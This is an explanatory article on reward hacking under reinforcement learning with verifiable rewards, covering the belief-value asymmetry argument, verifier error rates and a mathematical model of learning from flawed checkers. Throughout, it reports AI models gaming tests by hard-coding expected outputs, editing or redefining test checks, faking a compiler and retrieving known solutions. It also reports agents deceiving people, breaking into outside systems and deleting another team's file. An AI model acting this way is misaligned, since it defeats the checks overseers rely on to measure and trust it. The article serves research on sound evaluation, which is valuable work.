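# How Reality Corrects AI Systems Through Measurements That Can Be Gamed

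## The claim that reality corrects beliefs but not values

The belief–value asymmetry is a claim from AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The claim is that reality corrects an AI system's false beliefs far more reliably than anything corrects its bad values. "Belief" here means whatever inside the system determines its predictions about the world, and "value" means whatever determines which outcomes it works towards. If the claim is right, developers can expect an AI system's skills to become dependable as training goes on, but they don't have the same reason to expect its aims to become dependable.

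The claim concerns training because that is where most of a modern AI model's beliefs and goals have to come from. Nobody writes them by hand. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss (a measure of error) or raise a reward (a measure of success). The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which direction of change in each weight would improve the measure, then moves the weight slightly in that direction.

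### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in 2022, in points 21 and 22 of "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) built with current methods would kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, hosts the text.

Point 21 begins with beliefs. Questions such as what the environment is like, or which outputs would have which effects, have close to a single answer. A model with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects whatever produced them. The correction also fits easily with the rest of what the model has learned about prediction.

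Goals differ from beliefs, on this account, because there is no single right utility function for the world to enforce. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Yudkowsky writes of "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning that an agent could hold any of many different goals, think carefully about them, and find no reason to switch. Many goals also favor the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. Suppose an agent trains on game levels in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end. "Fetch the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every level, so the two goals can't be distinguished by reward unless somebody moves the coin.

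In point 22, Yudkowsky adds an argument from simplicity. He holds that a fairly simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work at all, and so why general intelligence exists rather than only a collection of special-purpose tricks. He sees no comparably simple core of alignment, meaning the match between a system's goals and the goals its designers intended. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, made the same point that year with a metaphor. He argued that good capabilities form an "attractor well", because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. The well doesn't determine what the system optimises for, and no well of similar strength pulls that goal towards the one the designers chose.

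Both writers use human evolution as evidence. Natural selection optimised early humans only for spreading their genes. Once their intelligence became general, humans became able to land on the Moon, but they were still motivated by food and sex rather than a wish to maximise offspring, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky grants that this is the only observed case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence, so it provides one precedent for the pattern but cannot show how often the pattern holds.

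The argument has five premises:

1. A false belief about the world produces wrong predictions, and training penalises them.
2. Corrections to beliefs converge. The world has roughly one true description, and one compact set of reasoning methods works across many subjects, so a repair in one place helps in others.
3. Many different goals produce the same behaviour on a limited set of training cases, and therefore earn the same score.
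4. Nothing pushes a model from one of these equally scoring goals to the goal its designers intended, and no simple core of good values exists for training to find.
5. A sufficiently capable model will act in situations far from its training cases, where the goals lead to different behaviour.

The conclusion is that once a system's capabilities begin to carry over to very new situations, they will carry over further than its alignment does.

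The argument allows that a model can know human values, because training can correct its beliefs about what people approve of. Soares therefore thinks that a language model's ability to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions is little evidence either way about how hard alignment is. Critics reply that developers also train models on human preferences, which penalizes bad values too. In points 18 to 20 of his list, Yudkowsky raises a separate objection to such penalties, which is that a learner can earn a good score by deceiving or replacing whoever gives it.

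### Two channels of learning

Premise 1 describes prediction, which is how a language model's training begins. The model receives the start of a recorded text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the text. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the recorded token more probable.

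Here a prediction counts as correct when it matches the written record. The record is usually accurate enough, since people wrote most of it while trying to describe the world. But if thousands of documents repeat the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake.

The other channel is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. No record supplies the right output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Language models usually undergo reinforcement learning at this later stage.

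Two versions of it differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, and developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings and to score new outputs in their place. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each attempt. It might compare a final answer with an answer key, or run a piece of code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, kept the mathematical objective of RLHF and replaced the reward model with a checking function. In a common notation, training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

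$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the model's attempt and $v$ is the checker's score. The second term charges the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, and $\beta$ sets the price.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with removing both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way of training large reasoning models after their initial stage. RLVR also appeals because a program that runs code looks much more like correction by reality than a person's opinion does.

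### What a score measures

A verifier is any procedure that scores a learner's output automatically, such as a test suite, an answer checker, a proof checker, or another language model acting as judge. The intended reward is the score the designer would give if they could observe the real result perfectly. The proxy reward is the score the learner receives in training.

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a right one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that the intended reward itself depends on a choice by the designer. If the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a correct final answer, accepting a correct answer that rests on faulty steps counts as a false positive.

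A small programming task shows how the errors arise. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, introduced a collection of 974 short Python problems called MBPP. Crowdworkers wrote each problem as a brief description with a sample solution and three tests. One problem asks for a function that removes the first and the last occurrence of a given character from a string. Its tests are:

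- from "hello", remove "l" and get "heo";
- from "abcda", remove "a" and get "bcd";
- from "PHP", remove "P" and get "H".

The character occurs at most twice in each of these strings, so a program that deletes every occurrence passes all three tests even though it is wrong. Given "hellolloll" and the letter "l", it returns "heoo" instead of "helollol". Austin and colleagues inspected the solutions from their best model and found that all of them passed by deleting every occurrence.

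That looks like an honest misreading of the task, but another case does not. A problem asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers, the sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one of its three tests used a real Woodall number, 383, and the model could see the tests in its prompt. It wrote a program meant to return "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy reward by a route the designer did not intend. Austin and colleagues saw it only very occasionally, and their model had not undergone reinforcement learning on test results, so it had not learned the trick by being rewarded for passing tests.

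Some tests in the same collection had the opposite error and could reject a correct program. They compared decimal numbers for exact equality, so a program could fail because of a rounding difference in the last digit.

### From fact to weight update

When developers use such tests as a training reward, several steps lie between whether the program does what the person wanted for every string and how the model's weights change. Each step can fail in a different way.

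| Step | In the string example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From wish to task | A crowdworker describes the wanted function in a sentence | The sentence is vague, or asks for something else |
| From task to measurement | The worker writes three tests | The tests leave out cases that matter, or list a wrong expected answer |
| From measurement to verdict | Software finds the program in the model's response, runs it and compares the results | The software misses the program, insists on an exact match where a near one would do, or lets the program alter the check |
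| From verdict to score | Three passes become 1, anything less becomes 0 | A nearly right program earns the same 0 as gibberish |
| From score to weight update | Training compares the attempt with other attempts at the same task | The update strengthens whatever scored well, right or wrong |

The last step deserves a closer look, because it is where a wrong verdict turns into a changed model. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It draws a group of attempts at one task and gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, an "advantage":

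$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the string task. Two are correct, three delete every occurrence, and three crash. The three tests give a reward of 1 to the five programs that run, so each of those five has an advantage of about +0.77 and each crash has −1.29. If the designer had scored the real result, only the two correct programs would have earned a 1. Their advantage would have been +1.73, and the three that delete every occurrence would have had −0.58. The faulty tests therefore reverse the sign of the correction for the programs that delete every occurrence and weaken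 it for the correct ones.

Now suppose that all eight attempts delete every occurrence, as the best model's solutions did. They all receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. Sound tests would not help with this group, because all eight attempts would score 0 and the advantages would still be zero. They would help if one program were correct and the other seven wrong. The correct program would then have an advantage of about +2.65, whereas under the original three tests all eight would score 1 and training would not reinforce the correct one.

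A program can pass all three tests and still be wrong. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 of the problems. Their model had passed the original tests on 33 of these but passed both sets on only 29, so roughly 12% of its apparent solutions were false positives, though the sample is small. Zhang (2026) examined the same collection as a training reward in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using an extended set of about 105 tests per problem, compared with about three in the original. Before any training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

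That figure is also uncertain, because the extended tests can make mistakes too. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had earned a reward during training and then failed the extended tests, and could confirm only about 48% of them as wrong. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected and programs that had failed on inputs the task did not allow. Checking the training reward required the extended tests, and checking those required a person to decide the cases using written rules.

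### A qualification to the first premise

Accounts of RLVR often treat the verifier's result as the truth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, says the method's key advantage over RLHF is that it has no reward-model error, except when a solution passes the check without being correct. These false positives include both the program that deletes every letter and the program hard-coded for 383. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

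Premise 1 therefore needs more careful wording. Training penalises a false belief when it leads to an output that the record or the verifier marks down. If the verifier accepts the output, training does not penalise the belief and may even strengthen it. Training can also penalise a true belief if the verifier rejects a correct output.

The string program also fits Yudkowsky's description of a misaligned goal almost word for word. It agrees with the measure on a particular range of test cases and departs from what the designer wanted on a wider range. Yet its fault is a lack of skill, which reality is supposed to correct. Whether reality does correct it depends on how easily a learner finds such gaps between the measure and what the designer wanted, and on what else in its training or use would expose them.

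## How unit tests, answer checkers and reward code are exploited

How easily a learner finds such a gap depends partly on where the gap is. Gupta and Joshi trace verifier errors to four places: the reference answer may be wrong, the software may fail to extract or recognise the model's answer, the check may test too little, or the learner may be able to alter the check. The program that deleted every letter passed because the check tested too little.

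Some of these errors are much easier to exploit than others. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when a learner can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. A wrong entry in an answer key helps a learner on one question, and only if the learner gives the same wrong answer, but a phrase that makes a judging model accept any answer works on every question.

### Wrong reference answers

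Answer keys contain many mistakes, even though they are usually treated as "ground truth". According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions. In a sample of tasks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors. One team deliberately built a bad answer key from model answers that had been marked wrong, then found that 16.4% of them were right, either because the original key was incomplete or because the software had failed to match equivalent answers.

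A reference can also go out of date. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied explanations of decisions under a policy written as code, so every case could be checked exactly. An outdated copy of the policy, missing one rule, gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 possible situations.

### Right answers that the software does not recognise

An answer checker finds the final answer in a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. It mostly errs by rejecting right answers, because a right answer can take many forms, such as "1/2" and "0.5", and the key usually lists only one. A wrong answer passes only if it happens to match the key, which is rare.

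The figures Gupta and Joshi collected fit this explanation. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers vary more in wording, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct.

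Whether a mathematics checker accepts a correct answer depends largely on its settings. Auditors tested four configurations of popular checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on about half. The auditors also found a rare case of a checker accepting wrong answers. It accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

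Models adapt to false negatives too, usually harmlessly. Some have learned to append the formatting command that a checker looks for, and in one experiment a model switched to answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

### Checks that test too little

Unit tests have the opposite problem. Sound tests pass every correct program, but they can also pass a wrong one, as happened with the letter-deleting program. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, the largest drops in measured success rates ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%.

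Larger programming tasks have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified tests models on repairing real software faults. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% with a single try. The attacker was searching for holes in the tests, so these figures show how common the holes are, not how often an ordinary learner finds one.

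How well extra tests fix this problem depends on who writes them. When language models wrote extra tests for such tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. Proof checkers have a related limit, since they certify the formal statement they are given even if it misstates the intended problem.

Language models used as judges also tend to err towards accepting answers. In one study using MATH-500 competition problems, a language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Judges probably accept wrong answers because they respond to how correct solutions usually read, and a model in training can imitate that style without solving the problem. Some judges have approved a response that was only a colon. When responses contained only a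 single symbol or a stock opening, two models from 2024, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, wrongly approved them an average of 80.6% and 14.6% of the time, respectively.

A judge can seem reliable early in training and fail later. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a model on mathematics with several verifiers and, at each checkpoint, had GPT-4o rescore responses to 1,000 training questions. With one fine-tuned judge, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's score after about 450 iterations. With the rule-based checker, the two did not diverge in this way. Combining judges helps less than it might seem to, because their mistakes overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

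These tendencies have exceptions. One reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on its family. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, for example, a verifier that checked only the final decision did no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

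### Listing labels in place of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on a check that tests too little. Models received descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and had to find a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker applies the proposed rule to those same trains and tests whether it gives the right labels.

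A model can satisfy that checker without finding a rule. Sometimes the models wrote "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" and so on through the list. In other cases they wrote something in the form of a rule, but it classified a train as eastbound if it contained any of a list of individually named cars.

To tell real rules from lists of names, Helff and colleagues checked each answer again after renaming every train and car but keeping their colours and other attributes. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check and failed the renamed one. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, and the table gives results for the hardest 250.

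| Model | Hard tasks solved with a real rule | Hard tasks passed by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

The ordinary checker would have marked GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, as correct on about 77% of the hard tasks, but the model had found a real rule for 3%.

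None of the models without RLVR produced a shortcut on any task. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that RLVR causes shortcuts, but the comparison alone can't establish that. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models they tested had undergone RLVR yet took no shortcuts. The OLMo pair in the table is more informative because OLMo 3.1 had the same kind of training as OLMo 3, but more of it.

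Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only whether the reward came from the ordinary checker or the renaming checker. For about the first 250 steps, the copy trained on the ordinary checker scored about equally on both checks. Then its ordinary score kept climbing while its score under renaming levelled off, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The copy trained on the renaming checker never developed a gap. So in this setting, the incomplete check was enough to teach the shortcut, and switching to the renaming checker was enough to prevent it. The fix depended on knowing that a real rule must still work after renaming, and designers of other tasks may not be able to specify such a requirement as precisely.

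### Visible tests and held-out tests

Most programs have no neat equivalent of renaming the trains, but developers can keep a held-out test that doesn't count toward the score the learner receives. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents, which are models that write, run and revise code over many steps. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent is given a written specification and tests that each exercise one feature. The held-out tests combine those features in ways the specification already requires, and a reference program for each task passes both sets.

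Every model tested could reach near-perfect scores on the visible tests, but scores on held-out tests were often far lower. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search procedure. Large gaps were more common on larger tasks. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. Program length explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't reliably predict the gap on any single task.

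The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's Codex agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that didn't compile anything. It recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs for them, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the fake one. No weights changed, but selecting by visible score favoured gaming the tests, as one would fear training might.

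Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores "reward hacking", which is too broad, since they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote pieces of code that each worked alone but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the part that grouped results couldn't handle columns from two joined tables. This is closer to the letter-deleting program than to the fake compiler, because the agent had built something incomplete and had no reason to continue once the visible tests passed.

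Missing tests are only part of the problem. When the agent could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task, but it grew by 25 points for the compiler task and hardly changed for several others. Better tests seem to help more when the agent can do the work but has had no signal to do it than when it finds the work too hard.

### Altering the check

The remaining exploit is to edit the test file or the code that computes the score. A learner with access to either does not need to find an untested case.

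Gupta and Joshi describe two training experiments in which models could change the code that scored them. In one, two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first studied worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, and two of these models began to cheat within 100 training steps. In the other experiment, a small model called Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts. Models that can change their scoring code don't always do so, but once a model has found a way to cheat, training can make it cheat almost every time.

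In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often finished models cheat on unit tests. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that identifies primes to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. A program that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass counts as cheating.

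GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks adapted from SWE-bench when a single expected value was wrong, and on 54% when the altered tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with a single wrong value, its rate was 2.9%. The models used four methods:

- editing the tests, despite the instruction not to;
- redefining what "equal" means, so that any comparison succeeds;
- counting how often the tests call a function, and changing its answer accordingly;
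- recognising a particular test and returning the value it expects.

Only the first of the four methods requires permission to change the tests. Zhong and colleagues blocked it by making the test files read-only, but the other three remained available. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks, where seeing the tests helps with honest work.

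### Telling a model not to cheat

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested whether asking a model not to cheat would stop it from reward hacking, and no wording came close. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures from June of that year. With the original prompt, the model hacked the reward in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. The rate was 70% with "Please do not reward hack" and also with a longer appeal explaining that researchers would use the result to fight Alzheimer's disease. It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. All the rates are multiples of five, which suggests a small number of runs for each wording, so the drops to 70% and the rise to 95% are weak evidence that those wordings had any effect.

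Zhong and colleagues found that stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on one of their test sets, which had short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of these problems with mild instructions and 1% with the strictest, while the rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from above 85% to 33%. Strict wording had much less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

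Besides forbidding cheating, the strict prompt told the model to look critically at the tests, and to stop and explain if any of them were wrong. This gave the model an acceptable alternative to passing the tests. Another of their experiments also suggests that such an alternative can reduce cheating. When they let models flag a faulty task for a human and quit, GPT-5's cheating on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. METR's prompts asked the model not to cheat but offered no such alternative. This may account for some of the difference between the two sets of results, but the tasks also differed, and no one has run the comparison needed to settle the question.

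### Cheating rates in 2026

Newer models still cheat on tests. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. METR had meant to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270, and discarding the affected runs gave 71, with enormous uncertainty. The cheating had made it hard to tell how skilled the model was, and METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

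METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider investigation, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to internal models. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on the investigation, reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating.

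The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen similar behaviour in its evaluations. It used a language model to search the evaluation records for prohibited actions, and it had not prompted any model to cheat. AISI treats the rates it found as lower bounds, because the search can miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in AISI's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

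Some models cheat by looking up the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information it was not meant to have during an evaluation. Rogero cites an analysis by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, another set of software repairs. A model that audited the attempts judged that in 63% of the successful ones, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A retrieved solution may be correct, so a better test of the program would not catch the problem. The score is misleading only as a measure of what the model can do unaided.

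The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often agents running on 20 models cheat during ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven lowest all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0%.

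The tracker also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was using. This breached a boundary and would matter even if no score existed. The tracker's figures therefore can't be compared with those from *ImpossibleBench*, where honest success was impossible by design.

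The spread shows that a capable agent need not cheat frequently. A very low rate is good news only if the testers can detect cheating well. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. It added that a much cleaner record in a later model could be more concerning if the model had learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan's published rates give no evidence that this has happened, but a rate alone can't rule it out.

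### Whether abler models cheat more

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that Cursor also found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In *SpecBench*, weaker models had larger gaps. Among the GPT-5 models that Helff and colleagues tested, the strongest took 4 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and the weakest took 368.

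The studies disagree partly because only some of their tasks can be solved honestly. A stronger model can solve more of the train puzzles and build more of the databases, so it has less need to cheat. On an impossible task, no model can pass honestly, and a stronger one may be better at finding a way to cheat. Difficulty relative to the model's ability seems to matter more than ability alone. Helff and colleagues found more than 90% of all shortcuts in the harder half of their tasks, and a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero summarises, found that models that didn't cheat on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions.

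Exploits can also become more common with more reasoning effort and more training. GPT-5 Mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and about 83 at high effort, while also solving more puzzles without them. According to Zhao and colleagues, reinforcement learning after initial training was associated with a rise in exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9% on Thaman's benchmark. When training rewards cheating, the cheating can also spread to other behavior.

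People disagree less about what more capable models can do once they start exploiting tests. Rogero describes a progression from accidental exploits, such as a simulated boat that circled to collect points instead of finishing its race, to multi-step plans that a model reasons through explicitly. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into outside organisations' systems, apparently to do better on their tests.

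## Why training against flawed tests still teaches real skill

Developers have trained models against flawed tests and got models that are much better at programming and mathematics, even though models can exploit such tests in many ways. Much of the reason is that training can work with a checker that makes mistakes, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This gives no reassurance about a wrong answer that passes more reliably than a right one.

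### One number for the quality of a checker

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether a checker's mistakes only slow a model's learning or can reverse it. They describe the checker by Youden's index, $J = a - b$, where $a$ is the fraction of right answers it accepts and $b$ is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1, one that accepts answers at random has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J.

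The simplest version of the mathematical model treats every attempt at a task as either right or wrong and assumes the checker errs at random, so every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are wrong. One number inside the AI system, $z$, sets this share through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so raising $z$ makes wrong attempts more common. The derivation takes four steps.

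1. An attempt earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. The average reward is $q = a(1-p) + bp = a - Jp$, and the standard deviation of the reward is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$.
2. Under GRPO's formula, a right attempt has an average advantage of $(a-q)/\sigma$ and a wrong one $(b-q)/\sigma$. The gap between them is $J/\sigma$.
3. Training moves $z$ in proportion to each attempt's advantage times the effect of $z$ on the logarithm of that attempt's probability. The effect is $1-p$ for a wrong attempt and $-p$ for a right one. Averaging over both kinds gives $-p(1-p)J/\sigma$.
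4. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, the share of wrong answers therefore changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Apart from J and the minus sign, every factor on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, however many mistakes the checker makes. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The average reward cancels in the second step, so a lenient checker does less harm than one might expect. Any reward a right answer gains from leniency, a wrong answer gains too, and training responds only to the difference between their rewards.

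Suppose a set of tests passes 95% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.65, and 60% of a model's attempts are wrong. The average reward is 0.95 − 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.56 and its standard deviation is about 0.496, so $J/\sigma$ is about 1.31. With a perfect checker, J would be 1, the average reward 0.4, the standard deviation about 0.490, and $J/\sigma$ about 2.04. The model therefore learns at about 64% of the speed it would with a perfect checker, even though the tests pass 30% of its wrong programs.

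The slowdown grows as the model improves. Training runs at about 61% of the ideal speed when only 10% of attempts are wrong, and at about 28% when 1% are wrong. By then most of the variation in reward comes from right programs that the tests reject, which makes the signal from the few wrong programs hard to detect.

If training also penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier version, as the RLVR formula in the first section does, the model never quite stops giving wrong answers. Training levels off when the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. A less accurate checker weakens the effect of the reward, so more wrong answers remain. Random errors in the checker then lower the model's final accuracy as well as slowing its progress.

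### A wrong program that always passes

The exploits in the previous section violate the assumption that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. The program that deleted every letter passed its three tests every time, and so would a program that overwrites the tests.

The difference shows when the wrong attempts in the example are split into two kinds and the tests stay the same. Suppose 40% of attempts are right, 55% are ordinary wrong programs that pass 30% of the time, and 5% are copies of one wrong program that always passes. The average reward is now 0.595. On average, a right program has an advantage of +0.72, an ordinary wrong program −0.60, and the program that always passes +0.83. Training therefore reinforces the program that always passes slightly more per attempt than it reinforces right programs, because the tests sometimes reject right programs.

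At this stage the tests still look sound. They accept about 36% of all wrong programs, so J is 0.59 and the share of wrong answers falls. But training removes the ordinary wrong programs first. That leaves right programs, which pass 95% of the time, and the trick, a wrong program that always passes. J is then 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so by the same equation the share of wrong answers rises. When 90% of the programs are right and 10% are copies of the trick, the average advantage is −0.02 for a right program and +0.22 for the trick. If training continues for long enough, the trick replaces the right programs.

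The trick may take a very long time to take over. When it makes up 1% of attempts, its growth rate under the equation is about 3,300 times smaller than the rate at which wrong answers declined in the earlier example. A short training run could end with a skilled model and no visible sign of the takeover. If the tests never reject a correct program, J for the final contest is exactly zero, and the reward favors neither kind of program.

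The trick has a much larger advantage if training mostly changes which approach a model takes. A model can choose to try to write a correct program but can't guarantee success, and in the original example an honest try passed 56% of the time. A trick that always passes therefore earns 44 points more reward on average than an honest try, instead of 5, and the gap widens on harder tasks. This fits the finding by Helff and colleagues that shortcuts cluster among difficult puzzles.

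### Random errors in practice

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps. They scored each program with tests they treated as correct, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts before the model received them. Before training, the model could solve about 12.8% of new problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | New problems solved after training |
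|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The effect of training reversed sharply at J = 0. Training with a checker only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of the model's ability, while training with one that accepted 70% of wrong programs still improved the model somewhat. The runs were too short to test the stronger prediction that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy.

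At equal J, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. The equation suggests why. When about 87% of attempts are wrong, a strict checker, which never accepts a wrong program, gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. For a task at the model's average starting level, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.56 with the strict checker and 0.68 with the lenient one.

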